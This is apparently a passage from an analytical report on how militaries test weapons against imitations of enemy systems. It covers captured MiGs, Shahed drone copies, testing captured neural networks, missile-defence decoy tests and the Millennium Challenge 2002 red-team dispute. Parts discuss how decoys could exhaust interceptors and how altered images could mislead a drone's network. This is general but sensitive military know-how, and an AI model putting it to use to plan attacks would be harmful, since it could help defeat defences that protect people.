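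Other teardowns raise the same difficulty. Euromaidan Press' *Russia's AI-enabled "Klin" drone runs on US-made Nvidia modules* describes a smaller munition with an older Nvidia computer and an Australian flight controller. Mark Tyson of Tom's Hardware reported a Ukrainian official's claim that a new Shahed version, the MS001, carries a Jetson Orin and identifies targets on its own. TechRadar quotes a description of a Molniya drone that had only a camera and a computer. Such a drone transmits nothing that a distant receiver could record, so analysts depend on capturing one.

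If the memory survives the crash, analysts may be able to read the firmware, the software stored in the device. Firmware can show behaviour that the parts can't, such as the conditions that make a drone switch from satellite navigation to its camera. But analysts recover the machine's instructions without the programmers' notes, so they need time to work out what each piece does. They also have to find the important files. A US Air Force exploitation squadron asked for better tools to sort recovered data, and Riverside Research's *Augmenting Foreign Materiel Exploitation* describes language models that translate, summarise and label the files.

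Engineers use bench trials to check whether the analysts have understood the device. They power up a recovered part, send it artificial signals and record its response, for instance by increasing the jamming until a receiver can no longer determine its position. They learn only how the part responds to the signals they thought to send. A flight trial shows how the parts work together, but it requires an aircraft that can still fly.

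### Flying captured MiGs

The United States got such a machine through Israel. An Iraqi captain, Munir Radfa, defected to Israel on 16 August 1966 in a MiG-21, a Soviet fighter that American pilots were meeting over Vietnam. Israel lent the aircraft to the US Air Force from 23 January to 8 April 1968, according to Richelson (2013), who edited a collection of declassified documents on the programme. The report on the project, code-named Have Doughnut, records 102 flights totalling 77 hours, as quoted in *The U. S. Air Force “Have Doughnut” Project* (2018). *EXPLOITATION OF SOVIET MiGs AT AREA 51*, a veterans' page from Roadrunners Internationale, lists 58 of those flights for Air Force and Navy tactics, 26 for performance and handling, and nine for infrared measurements.

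The Foreign Technology Division's *Have Doughnut-Tactical* (1969) describes tests that progressed from simple comparisons to mock combat. An American fighter and the MiG flew side by side at the same speed, both pilots opened their throttles together, and observers noted which aircraft pulled ahead. The MiG then flew scripted mock fights against one opponent before facing two and four.

The trials revealed several weaknesses in the MiG that American pilots could exploit. Below 15,000 feet, it shook so badly above 595 knots (685 mph) that its pilot could not use it as a weapon. The pilot could not see into a 50-degree cone behind him, and the engine took 14 seconds to go from idle to full power. The testers therefore advised F-4 crews to bring the fight to low altitude, attack from the blind cone and escape by outrunning the MiG. These weaknesses came from the aircraft's shape, cockpit and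 engine, so the Soviet Union could not remove them without rebuilding the aircraft.

Most of the results agreed with what intelligence analysts had already estimated. One exception was that the MiG turned about a quarter of a g worse at subsonic speeds than the charts showed. The Air Force's evaluators nevertheless concluded that intelligence reports "could never substitute" for the trials. That seems fair, because some findings depended on how two pieces of equipment interacted, and analysts could have missed these even with perfect knowledge of the MiG's performance. For example, the radar warning receiver in the F-105, an American fighter-bomber, did not warn its pilot early enough to defeat the MiG's missile attack.

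By the report's own account, the trials were limited to daytime flights in clear weather with a single aircraft of one version. The division's table of MiG-21s outside the Soviet forces in eastern Europe lists 417 of the C and E models, which include the version tested, and 1,162 of the later D and F models.

Flying the aircraft also could not show the testers how North Vietnam used it in combat. North Vietnamese controllers on the ground used radar to guide MiG-21s behind American formations for one fast pass. In 80 per cent of North Vietnam's air-to-air kills, the victims did not know they were under attack, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Have Doughnut* (2010). The testers knew about these attacks from combat reports and copied them in the first mock fights.

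Two MiG-17s, an older type, followed in 1969 and flew 172 and 52 sorties. From 1977 to 1988 the Air Force ran Constant Peg, a secret squadron in Nevada whose pilots flew MiG-17s, MiG-21s and MiG-23s against American crews. By then the purpose was mainly training. The squadron flew more than 15,000 sorties and trained almost 6,000 aircrew, according to the National Museum of the US Air Force's *CONSTANT PEG*. Two of its pilots and one of its maintainers died in accidents.

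Even a whole squadron of MiGs gave only a partial picture. Sorties lasted about 20 minutes, and nobody flew at night or in bad weather, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Constant Peg* (2007). The squadron had no manuals and few spare parts. When it ran short of MiG-21 brakes, it sent out worn ones to be copied, and six weeks later it received new brakes that reproduced the wear.

Analysts who have only one specimen can't tell which features the designer intended. The problem is worse with the Geran because, according to Bondar and Errera, Russian factories build competing designs, try improvised changes in combat and quickly drop the failures. A captured Geran may therefore be an experiment that Russia never repeats.

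It is hard to say how much Constant Peg improved results in war. The museum says many people credit it with part of the American success against Iraq in 1991, when US Air Force pilots destroyed 40 Iraqi fighters and lost no aircraft to enemy aircraft. But only 12 of the 40 were MiG-21s or MiG-23s, so practice against those two types cannot explain most of the result.

### Approving a model for tests

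Few weapons developers can test against a captured machine. Most use imitation equipment or software, and someone has to decide whether the imitation is good enough. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Use of Foreign Materiel Exploitation Results* (1997) describes the Pentagon's two steps for making that decision. Threat validation documents how the imitation differs from the real system, and accreditation then certifies that the imitation is acceptable for a particular test.

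An approved imitation of an enemy system can differ from the real one, provided that testers know what the differences are. The Have Doughnut evaluators recommended the F-5, a small American fighter, as a stand-in for the MiG-21. The F-5 performed much like the MiG up to Mach 1.2 (1.2 times the speed of sound) but could go little faster, while the MiG could reach Mach 2.05. The F-5 was therefore suitable for practicing close combat, but it would have given misleading results in a test of high-speed interception.

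The armed services spent about $117 million examining foreign equipment in fiscal year 1996. The Inspector General's auditors found that testers received the results on time, but that the services did not always use the results to check their simulators. The Navy's air command had 41 threat simulators in use at China Lake, California, and had validated 11. Newer data from captured equipment then showed that two of those 11 no longer matched the current threat, leaving nine with a current validation. The 30 unvalidated simulators may have been accurate, but nobody had documented how they differed from the threat. The Navy agreed to write a common validation process.

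Since 2000, a joint office of the Pentagon's operational test directorate (DOT&E) and the Defense Intelligence Agency has overseen much of this work. DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Threat Resource Activity* reports that in fiscal year 2025 the office completed 20 radio-frequency, infrared and optical threat models and delivered more than 50 detailed models that react to what the tested system does. The office's database covers about 3,380 threats and just over 2,000 imitations, targets and pieces of foreign equipment. Unless many of those 2,000 items each cover several threats, a large share of the threats have no counterpart to test against. The report gives no measure of how closely the models match the real systems.

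Much of the delay comes from acquiring the equipment. In an earlier account, DOT&E explained that foreign systems become available unpredictably and take a long time to acquire, so officials struggle to budget for purchases in the right year and miss opportunities. Have Doughnut's tactical report appeared on 1 August 1969, almost three years after Radfa's defection, though pilots may have been briefed sooner.

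### A copied Shahed as target and weapon

A small Pentagon team began reverse-engineering a Shahed drone that Ukraine had recovered, according to a Wall Street Journal account relayed by Jacobs in *US military deploys low-cost "Lucas" drone built from reverse-engineered Iranian tech*. SpektreWorks, an Arizona company, worked with the military on a lookalike. TWZ's *American-Made Shahed-136 Kamikaze Drone Clones Being Tested By Marines* describes the lookalike as primarily a target that imitates the Shahed, but also a weapon.

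SpektreWorks markets the target version as the FLM 136. The armed version is LUCAS, the Low-cost Uncrewed Combat Attack System. Parsch (2025), in *Directory of U.S. Military Rockets and Missiles*, judges that LUCAS is "most likely" an FLM 136 with a warhead. Simkins (2026), in *US confirms first combat use of LUCAS one-way attack drone*, reported that US forces first used it in combat in the strikes on Iran of 28 February 2026.

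The FLM 136, an American copy of the Shahed, has a similar shape but is lighter. Army Technology gives its length as 3 metres and its payload as up to 18 kg. Bondar and Errera give the length of Russia's first version of the Shahed as 11.5 feet (3.5 metres), and Mediafax's *Războiul dronelor ieftine* puts the Shahed's warhead at 50 kg. An air-defence crew could use the FLM 136 to practise recognising and tracking a drone of that shape, but it would be a poor guide to how much damage a Shahed can take before it falls, or what its warhead does to a building. Published top speeds for the FLM 136 range from 63 mph in Jacobs's article to almost 200 km/h (about 124 mph) in Mediafax's. The lower figure is probably the cruising speed, but a gunner who practised only on targets flying at 63 mph would aim too far behind a drone flying twice as fast.

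In August 2025, almost three years after the wreck at Kupiansk, the US Air Force was still seeking a drone "representative of the Shahed-136" in shape, performance and payload, according to FlightGlobal. By then Russia had changed the Geran's navigation, communications, payloads and propulsion. Bondar and Errera measure the pace of such changes in weeks. A target with the right shape remains useful until that shape changes, but it doesn't contain any of the Russian software.

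Iran may now be examining the American copy. Its army claimed on 25 October 2026 to have shot down a LUCAS over Bandar Abbas, and Iranian media published a photograph of the supposed wreckage (DeCamp, *Iranian Army Says It Shot Down US LUCAS Drone*, 2026). The United States had not confirmed the loss. During development, the Pentagon paired LUCAS with commercial satellite links and with software from the company Noda that controls several drones together, but Reuters could not establish which of these the drones used over Iran (*Fast-Tracked Suicide Drone Sees First Combat in Iran*, Reuters via Newsmax, 2026). Any planning software that runs at a command post would not be in the wreck, so even a genuine wreck may lack the most useful part.

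Militaries can also lose equipment outside battle. In September 2026 a Florida fisherman hauled in a drone that appeared to belong to the same family, and Eglin Air Force Base admitted losing it (Altman and Rogoway, 2026, *Shahed-136 Clone Found By Florida Fisherman*).

### Testing a captured neural network

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, that its developers set by training it on examples. Engineers learn very little from reading the weights, because no single number stands for "tank" or "attack", but if they can copy the weights, they can run the network and watch what it does. If the drone's computer is a Jetson Orin, they can easily obtain the same hardware, since Nvidia sells it to students and start-ups.

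This makes a network much easier to test than a MiG. The Have Doughnut team had one aircraft for eleven weeks and could not risk crashing it, whereas analysts can run a thousand copies of a network and lose nothing. Suppose they want to know when a drone's network recognises a truck. They might create three million images of the truck, covering every combination of 20 angles, 50 distances, 30 kinds of light and 100 backgrounds. A computer that processes 100 images a second would finish in just over eight hours. The analysts could then add camouflage netting or a decoy and run everything again. With the weights, they can also calculate which changes to an image would most alter the network's output, instead of finding them by trial and error.

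Such a test is exhaustive only for the conditions on the analysts' list. There are more than 10^362,000 possible colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for these networks, so nobody can test them all. The test images also have to resemble what the drone's camera would see.

The neural network is only part of the drone's software. It might give a decoy truck a score of 0.7, and the drone might be separately set to attack anything that scores above 0.6. If the operator raises that threshold to 0.8 before the next flight, the drone will ignore the decoy even though the network hasn't changed. Analysts who recover the network's weights without these settings can work out how the drone scores what it sees, but they can't tell which scores will lead it to attack.

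Some of the drone's behaviour may depend on messages it receives. The V2U's modem could carry an operator's commands, new target coordinates or nothing important, and analysts could not tell which from the stored network. They would be like testers who had the MiG but no reports about the controllers who guided it. Swarms are slightly easier to study if every drone runs the captured program, because analysts can run many copies together and let them exchange messages. They cannot do this for another type of drone in the swarm, or for a central computer that divides up the targets.

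The results also go out of date sooner. The MiG-21's low-altitude speed limit was as useful to American pilots in 1988 as in 1968, but a software update can remove a network's weakness without any visible change to the system. Old results are still a sensible place to start, because networks trained on similar images often share weaknesses, but testers can't confirm that a weakness is still there until they capture the new version.

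### Hidden modes, locked software and traps

Adversaries also hide some capabilities on purpose. A wartime reserve mode is a setting or behaviour that a military keeps unused in peacetime so that its opponents cannot prepare for it. For example, a radar crew might train for years on one set of frequencies and switch to another on the first day of a war. Analysts cannot rule out such a mode by collecting more peacetime recordings, because the recordings would look the same whether or not it exists.

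An intact capture can help, because the hardware limits what the system could do. If a captured transmitter covers a much wider range of frequencies than anyone has heard it use, analysts have reason to suspect a reserve mode. A hidden software mode may leave no such trace, because its owner can wait until war begins to load it. Likewise, an army could use one version of a neural network in exercises and keep a better one in storage. Threat validation cannot cover this gap, because testers cannot document how their threat model differs from behaviour that nobody has seen.

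Developers can also protect a device's contents in case it is captured. Encryption makes stored software unreadable without a key. Anti-tamper measures make the device harder to examine, for example by erasing its contents when someone opens it. Where these protections work, analysts may have the whole drone and still know little more than its parts list. If it still runs, they can observe how it responds to signals, but they cannot copy its network and test it millions of times.

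An opponent may deliberately leave behind a drone with an outdated network, or with a false weakness that invites the wrong countermeasure. It could also rig the device with explosives or with software that attacks the analysts' computers. Germany fitted some of its naval mines with hidden charges to harm examiners in the Second World War. Examiners therefore have to work slowly and on isolated equipment, so testers wait longer for a usable model. Comparing several specimens offers some protection against deception, particularly if some come from attacks that did damage, because an opponent is unlikely to plant a false weakness in the weapons it depends on.

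## Threat emulators and targets in weapons tests

A weapon on a test range needs something to detect, track and shoot at, which a threat model alone doesn't provide. Testers can use real foreign equipment, an emulator that copies its signals, a target that moves like it, or software that feeds simulated opponents to the weapon's sensors. The opponent's responses are the hardest thing to reproduce with any of these methods.

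### Ways to represent an opponent

Testing against real foreign equipment involves the least guesswork, but testers have little of it. The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, listed the 50 items it most wants for fiscal year 2026. It prioritizes systems that could expose weaknesses in American equipment such as GPS-guided weapons and the F-35 fighter.

Emulators are easier to obtain than the real systems. The simplest radar emulator transmits a fixed sequence of pulses, which is enough to check whether an aircraft's warning receiver recognises the radar. It cannot show whether the aircraft's jamming works, because it has no track of the aircraft for the jamming to break. A closed-loop emulator does track the aircraft and reacts to jamming as analysts believe the real radar would, so its reactions are only as accurate as their understanding of the radar's software.

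Testers can imitate some countermeasures without knowing the enemy's software. The Army, for example, is preparing to test a driverless transport vehicle that measures distances with lidar, a laser sensor. According to DOT&E, testers can imitate the lasers an enemy might shine at that sensor.

Substitute targets copy an opponent's movement and appearance. The US Navy's GQM-163 flies at supersonic speed, like some anti-ship missiles, but DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources*, a chapter of its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), notes that the target still needs the ability to fly those missiles' evasive manoeuvres and steep dives. Shooting down a GQM-163 therefore doesn't show that a ship can stop a missile that manoeuvres as the real ones do. For torpedo tests, the Navy is considering using submarines close to retirement as targets, which could move and react to the attack.

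Testers can also inject threats as data. A pilot in a real aircraft might see twenty enemy missiles on the display, all generated by a computer. This is a cheap way to stage a large attack, but it bypasses part of the weapon. If the software inserts a finished radar track, the test shows how the weapon responds to the track, but not whether its radar would have found the missile.

### What accreditation claims

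Officials should compare a threat emulator or target with intelligence about the real system before they accredit it for a test, as with the Navy's simulators at China Lake. But that intelligence is uncertain.

Suppose analysts estimate that an enemy missile can turn at 10 g, give or take 3 g, and engineers build a target that turns at exactly 10 g. The real missile might still manage 13 g. If an interceptor hits the target nine times out of ten, the tester can report a 90 per cent success rate against a 10 g missile. To estimate the success rate against the real missile, the tester would also have to fly targets at 7 g and 13 g, or show that the difference doesn't affect the success rate.

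Accrediting a threat emulator or target for one kind of test doesn't show that it is suitable for another. The F-5, for example, could stand in for the MiG-21 in close combat but not in high-speed interception. The accrediting official also doesn't claim that the intelligence was right, or that the enemy hasn't changed its missile since analysts last saw it.

### Rules for AI-enabled weapons

The Department of Defense's general testing rules already call for a realistic opponent. *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024) requires test planners to use the latest intelligence and include the relevant threats expected during a weapon's life, among them threats based on AI.

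The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101*, which took effect on 9 December 2024, adds procedures for AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Testers must keep an independent set of test data that they never share with the developers. The set must share no examples with the data used to build the system, and it must include "out-of-distribution" samples, which differ from anything in the training data. For a drone that recognises trucks, these might be pictures of trucks under a kind of netting absent from its training data. Survivability and lethality tests must also include attempts to deceive the AI and to corrupt its data.

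These rules stop a developer from training a system to pass a known test, but they cannot supply an example that the testers have not thought of.

The manual also excludes reinforcement learning, the kind of AI most likely to learn tactics, along with generative AI and "other advanced types of AI". The Pentagon plans to update it when test procedures for these types mature. The manual focuses on supervised learning, in which developers train a program on examples with known answers, such as photographs labelled "truck" or "bus". In reinforcement learning, a program acts, usually in a simulator, receives rewards for good results and adjusts its behaviour to earn more. This suits combat manoeuvres because the correct turn in a dogfight is harder to label than a photograph of a truck.

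A stock of hidden examples is a sensible test for an image recogniser, since its answer to one picture doesn't affect the next. Testing a drone that has learned to evade interceptors requires an opponent that responds, because each turn the drone makes affects the situation it faces next. If the drone and the interceptor each choose one of five manoeuvres every second, there are 25¹⁰, or about 95 trillion, possible sequences after ten seconds, and a recording of a real chase contains only one of them. For such a drone, an out-of-distribution sample would be an interceptor with unfamiliar tactics.

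The drone's behavior also depends on the opponent it faced in training. If the simulated interceptor always fired from long range, the drone may have learned to turn early, which could be a poor choice against an interceptor that waits until it is closer to fire.

Instruction 5000.98 and Directive 3000.09 still require weapons trained this way to be tested, but testers have no agreed procedure for the part that learned the tactics. The manual might cover only part of a weapon, applying to the network that recognises targets but not to the one that chooses manoeuvres. The standardised testing methods that the White House ordered in June 2026 could fill this gap if they cover reinforcement learning.

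Even for the AI it covers, the Department of Defense manual concentrates on the Pentagon's own systems. It directs testers to focus accreditation of mixed live and simulated environments on how faithfully they represent the Pentagon's system and its surroundings. That clause does not mention the opponent, although the Pentagon's general rules for accrediting simulations still apply. The glossary defines emergent behaviour as unexpected behaviour arising from interactions between simple components "within a complex AI system." Two weapons on opposite sides are not components of one system, so a tester could satisfy this definition without looking for risks from their interaction.

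The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) offers advice on earlier stages of testing, and its list of excluded topics does not mention reinforcement learning. It warns that opaque software and AI components lead to "unknown performance in untested scenarios", a phrase that fits a first encounter with an enemy system well. It recommends adversarial testing and automated searches for unusual results, among other methods. But it devotes only about two of its 180 pages to adversarial testing and has no separate section on emergent behaviour.

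### Missile-defence tests and their decoys

Tests of the US defence against intercontinental missiles show how much the results depend on the target chosen to imitate an enemy missile. This defence, the Ground-based Midcourse Defense system (GMD), has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California, intended mainly to stop a small North Korean attack. Each carries a kill vehicle about 1.4 metres long, meant to destroy a warhead in space by colliding with it.

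The kill vehicle has to choose its target with limited help from the ground. According to the American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), it first sees the warhead and the objects around it as points of light about a minute before impact, and it can make out their shapes only in the last few seconds. It compares what it sees with stored information about how the warhead should look. An attacker can exploit this by using balloons as decoys, because space has no air to slow a light balloon more than a heavy warhead. The attacker can also hide the warhead inside a balloon that looks like the decoys.

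The Pentagon's Missile Defense Agency's *Ballistic Missile Defense Intercept Flight Test Record* (2021) gives 12 intercepts in 19 attempts, but its test-by-test table shows 11 hits and 8 misses. The extra intercept probably comes from March 2019, when the agency fired two interceptors at one missile. Janes' *US Ground-based Midcourse Defense missiles score first salvo intercept, MDA says* reports that the first destroyed the mock warhead and the second then examined the debris and remaining objects. Counting both as intercepts should mean counting both as attempts, which would make the record 12 in 20.

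Laura Grego, in *Comments on the Ground-Based Midcourse Missile Defense Test Record* (2014), accepted only three of the four hits that the Pentagon had claimed since 2006. She later co-chaired the American Physical Society's study, so the study's count is not independent of hers. Breaking Defense reported in *No US missile defense system proven capable against 'realistic' ICBM threats* (2022) that she gave the study's earlier count at a webinar that year.

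| Count published | Hits | Attempts | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2014 | 9 | 17 | 53% | Pentagon, as given by Grego |
| July 2014 | 8 | 17 | 47% | Grego |
| August 2021 | 12 | 19 | 63% | Missile Defense Agency, summary |
| August 2021 | 11 | 19 | 58% | Missile Defense Agency, table |
| February 2022 | 10 | 19 | 53% | Grego, in Breaking Defense |
| February 2025 | 11 | 20 | 55% | American Physical Society |

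In five of the eight misses, the test failed before the kill vehicle could select a target. The kill vehicle failed to separate from its booster in three tests, and the interceptor never left the ground in the other two. In the remaining 14 tests, the kill vehicle hit 11 times, or 79 per cent, so better engineering could raise the overall rate considerably. The Missile Defense Agency does not attribute any of the misses to a decoy, although one entry, "kill vehicle and system sensor performance issues", is vague enough to include that possibility.

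A 79 per cent hit rate is weak evidence of how the system would perform in a real attack if the test decoys were easy to recognise. The American Physical Society reports that when tests included decoys, the test designers deliberately made them much brighter or dimmer than the warhead and programmed the interceptor in advance to use the difference. As of 2021, no test of the system had included what the Pentagon calls complex countermeasures. In every successful test, planners also picked a time when the sun would light the target brightly against a dark background. By 2016 the agency had launched only one interceptor at night, in December 2002, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Shielded from Oversight appendix 7* (2016). Its kill vehicle failed to separate, so the test gave no evidence of how well the sensor works at night.

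The Missile Defense Agency rejects the charge that its tests are unrealistic. Its spokesman Robert Carver told Breaking Defense that since 2017 the agency had tested the system twice against intercontinental missiles in operationally realistic scenarios. He said both missiles used countermeasures, and the interceptors still found and destroyed the warheads. Defense Daily's *Missile Defense Head Explains Test Success, Relation To Realistic Threat* reports that after the 2017 test, the agency's director, Vice Admiral Jim Syring, said the test had replicated a real threat that worried the agency. Agency officials and supporters have also argued that safety limits what a test can include and that outside critics lack classified data.

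Carver did not describe the countermeasures, so outsiders can't judge how difficult they were. The best available evidence comes from DOT&E, which assesses the system in both public and classified reports. Its public report, *Missile Defense System*, credits GMD with a demonstrated ability to stop a small number of missiles that use "simple countermeasures". It also finds that tests and simulations have included too little variety in realistic countermeasures, and that the agency often designs flight tests to demonstrate a new capability rather than for realism. These findings support both the critics' account of the tests and the agency's claim that the system can cope with some decoys.

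The remaining disagreement is about North Korea. *Space-based Missile Defense* (2026) argues that any country able to build a long-range missile and a warhead small enough for it could also build effective countermeasures. That inference is plausible, but it isn't evidence that North Korea has built them. North Korea also has its own testing problem, because it can't try decoys against the American sensors and so can't be sure they would work.

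The attacker, however, needs much less certainty. The American Physical Society expects operators to fire four or five interceptors at each object that might be the warhead. At four per object, the United States' 44 interceptors are enough for 11 objects. One missile carrying a warhead and ten convincing decoys could therefore use up all of them, leaving none for a second missile.

More realistic tests would be expensive and politically risky. Each test costs $200 million to $300 million, and the agency regards successful tests as a message to potential adversaries that missiles are a poor investment. A failure could suggest the opposite, so the agency has a reason to avoid decoys that might cause one. But a test the system is almost certain to pass provides little new information about how it would perform in a war.

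The agency conducted no live intercept test of the homeland system in fiscal year 2025, according to DOT&E's list of tests. In June 2025, a new radar in Alaska tracked a target representing an intercontinental missile, and GMD simulated the intercept. DOT&E has recommended "parametric" targets, whose features testers can vary methodically. The agency could make decoys steadily more like the warhead until the kill vehicle began to select the wrong object, rather than flying one best guess at a North Korean decoy. This measured limit would remain useful even if analysts later changed their minds about what North Korea had built.

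### Shortages of realistic threats

The same problem affects other weapons. DOT&E finds that rival powers are developing weapons faster than the Pentagon can produce validated, detailed models of them. Recent electronic-warfare programmes for ships had only two threat models validated by intelligence agencies. The Navy has no mobile target that accurately represents a diesel-electric submarine, and test ranges need more aircraft that can imitate a modern enemy fighter's radar and jamming.

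Some of the gaps directly concern autonomous weapons. The Navy will need accredited stand-ins for swarms of drones and unmanned boats to test shipboard lasers. DOT&E also wants continuously updated stand-ins for unmanned systems and a credible simulated range for testing autonomous systems. One new drone target would not be enough, because a swarm's behaviour depends on how its members coordinate, which is what testers know least about in an enemy swarm.

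DOT&E has a legal duty to comment on test resources, so a long list of needs is unsurprising. The list also doesn't show how many weapons passed tests they would have failed against a better imitation of the threat. But in both fiscal years 2024 and 2025, DOT&E put the need for realistic and emerging threats first among its five main challenges for missile defence.

Testers could use combat data to check how good their imitations of enemy weapons are. The Missile Defense Agency has analysed how its systems performed in real attacks, and DOT&E, the Pentagon's independent testing office, reports that this helped identify features to add to tests. DOT&E can't do the same for Patriot in Ukraine because it doesn't have access to the US Army's data, so it can't use that data to check whether test targets behave like the Iskanders that Patriot has faced.

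## Red teams, mirror-imaging and exercise rules

A target drone can fly like an enemy missile, but it can't decide to hold back until the defenders run short of interceptors. Militaries bring such decisions into a test by using a red team, a group of people who act as the opponent, usually called the opposing force in exercises. Unlike an emulator, a red team can choose a goal, look for a weakness on the other side and invent a tactic that no analyst has written down.

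A red team can try only the tactics that it thinks of and that the organisers allow. Suppose a system guarding an air base stops 90 per cent of attacks by a single wave of drones, 60 per cent of attacks that open with decoys, and 10 per cent of attacks by drones hidden in a delivery lorry. Safety rules forbid decoys, which might fall on a nearby road, and nobody on the red team thinks of the lorry. The system's success rate in the exercise is therefore 90 per cent. Without the safety rule, the red team could use decoys and bring the rate down to 60 per cent, but only a team that thought of the lorry could bring it down to 10 per cent.

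In symbols, let *v*(π) be the system's chance of success against tactic π, *M* the tactics the red team thinks of, *R* the tactics the rules allow, and Π everything the real opponent could do. As long as the red team uses only tactics that the opponent could use too,

min over π in *M* ∩ *R* of *v*(π) ≥ min over π in Π of *v*(π)

The worst result in the exercise can therefore be no worse than the worst result in war. A defender learns more from losing an exercise than from winning one, because a loss reveals a tactic that works, whereas after a win the untried tactics might still succeed.

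### Millennium Challenge 2002

A well-known dispute over a red team arose from Millennium Challenge 2002, an exercise held by the now-defunct U.S. Joint Forces Command in July and August of that year. The command wanted to assess "rapid decisive operations", its concept for winning future wars quickly. According to its *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report*, the exercise combined live forces with computer simulation, and more than 13,500 troops took part from 25 locations.

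The scenario was set in 2007 and had the American force, Blue, face a rogue general in a Gulf country. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, played the general and commanded the opposing force, Red. The exercise tested headquarters and concepts rather than autonomous weapons, but both sides of the dispute explained themselves in detail.

Van Riper (2002) described in *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* how he prepared his opening attack. He knew Blue could intercept electronic communications, so he sent his most sensitive orders by courier and had airfield towers signal aircraft with lights. Blue issued an eight-demand ultimatum that expired on 27 July. On 26 July he rehearsed over land with about two-thirds of the aircraft he planned to use, and Blue did not react. He expected war whatever he did, so he struck first from the air and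 sea and with missiles.

Jones writes in *How the U.S. military lost a $250 million war game in minutes* that 19 American ships, including the aircraft carrier, sank within ten minutes in the simulation. Van Riper's table lists some ships as destroyed and others as out of action, so a few of the 19 may have stayed afloat. Blue had received some warning from an intelligence summary of 15 July, which assessed Red's flights over water as consistent with training for a near-simultaneous strike on a valuable American ship.

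The controllers then ruled that Blue had lost only four ships, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship, and refloated the rest. Van Riper wrote that they had based the number on the "minimal ships needed" for Blue to carry on.

Red had faced restrictions from the start, and the controllers added more after the attack. Van Riper recorded these among others, with the reasons the controllers gave him:

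| Limit on Red | Controllers' reason |
|---|---|
| No major attacks at night, except in response to Blue | Too few staff to run the exercise around the clock |
| No attacks on Blue's deployment before the exercise began | Blue could not revise its orders during that period |
| No shooting down of a transport aircraft on 27 July | The computer handling the deployment could not stop or change its run |
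| Air-defence radars to transmit so that Blue could strike them | Blue had not created the conditions for its landings |
| No chemical weapons | Out of character for Red's general; later, Blue's response would be too highly classified for the exercise |
| Surrender on two of four islands | Blue could not gather enough force to attack all four |

Blue had more freedom with its equipment than Red. Red had to justify each of its capabilities in detail, while Blue fired 67 more ship-launched interceptors than it would have owned in 2007, even if the first 50 had arrived a year early.

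On 29 July the exercise director began sending instructions to Red's forces through Van Riper's chief of staff. Jones reports that Van Riper stepped down as commander and stayed on as an adviser. In early August Blue searched the simulation for Red's general and could not find him. The controllers then scripted his location each day until 9 August, when a Blue raid killed him as planned.

Van Riper concluded that from 29 July Blue no longer faced a "thinking and adaptive" enemy, and that the command could credibly present the event only as training.

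### The organisers' reply

*Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002) records how General Buck Kernan, who headed the command, and Major General Dean Cash, who directed its work on new concepts, responded at a Pentagon briefing that September. Kernan argued that Van Riper had judged an experiment as if it were an exercise. The organisers had many concepts to test, and the live forces could not wait for the simulated war. For example, they had the C-17 transport aircraft for only 36 hours. If Red had contaminated the landing area with chemicals, a real commander would have waited or landed elsewhere, but Kernan had neither the time nor the training areas to do so.

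Micah Zenko, who wrote a book on red teams, made a case similar to Jones's. About a fifth of the forces were training live, and they could not have trained realistically if the carrier group had stayed sunk.

Kernan also doubted that the attack would have gone so well against a real fleet. The live ships had to keep to training lanes, and the simulation moved their virtual counterparts to match. Red therefore found Blue's ships just offshore, whereas the Navy would normally have kept them over the horizon. The controllers had also switched off some of the ships' simulated defences because these had been attacking commercial traffic.

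Van Riper had already dealt with part of this objection. He wrote that a previously unrecognised fault in the simulation had prevented Blue's missiles from shooting down air-launched missiles. A retired naval officer therefore reassessed the losses without any hits from air-launched missiles, and only one ship, the cruiser *Antietam*, came off the list. The reassessment did not correct for the ships being in the wrong place, and Red's other missiles may still have met weaker defences than they would have at sea.

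The figure of 19 ships is therefore a poor estimate of what Red's tactics would do to a real carrier group, and refloating the fleet was a reasonable way to save the rest of the programme. The attack still revealed a weakness in Blue's planning. Cash said Blue's commander had sensed it coming but his staff had "absolutely no idea", and admitted that the "operational net assessment", a new intelligence method that should have warned them, had failed. Kernan put forward only two of the four main concepts for approval and held back operational net assessment, which counts against the charge that he meant to approve everything.

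The scripting after 29 July is harder to defend. Kernan had called the event "free play" beforehand. In September he said he wished he hadn't used the term, but he still denied that the organisers had decided the outcome in advance. His command later conceded in its final report that Red's "free-play was eventually constrained to the point where the end state was scripted". Organisers may have good reasons to script a victory, such as giving thousands of troops a chance to practise a landing, but they can't use a scripted victory as evidence that their concepts would defeat an enemy.

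The two sides also disagreed about the enemy's character. Cash said that his staff had created a character for whom some of the weapons Van Riper wanted to use made no sense. Van Riper wrote that the character he received was clearly willing to use chemical weapons if Blue's ground forces attacked his mainland. The organisers had the final say on how the enemy would think.

### From analysts' assumptions to software

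Mirror-imaging means assuming that an opponent thinks, builds and fights as one's own side does. In *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Heuer (1999) describes it as a way of filling gaps in knowledge. Intelligence analysts who don't know what a foreign government will do ask what their own government would do in its place and treat the answer as a forecast.

One of Heuer's examples is from 1977, when American intelligence had evidence of what looked like a nuclear test site in South Africa. Many analysts, especially those who knew least about the country, dismissed the evidence because they saw no enemy South Africa could use a bomb against. South Africa later admitted that it had built six bombs. The analysts' reasoning was sound if South Africa weighed its interests as they did, but they had not checked that assumption.

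In Millennium Challenge, the same habit affected how the controllers used a computer model to work out what Blue's strikes had done to Red's communications. They believed that once Blue had destroyed certain parts of the network, Red would switch to mobile and satellite phones, which Blue could intercept. But Van Riper planned to rely on couriers and on officers who knew each other well enough to act without detailed orders. Blue's intelligence database already described his approach, yet the controllers gave up their assumption only after detailed briefings.

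A program that plays the opponent in simulated battles, often called a red agent, can inherit assumptions from the side that built it. If its programmers take its rules from their own army's manuals, it will attack much as that army would. If it learns by imitating recordings of past exercises, it will copy the pilots in them, who may have trained at the same schools as the people it is meant to challenge.

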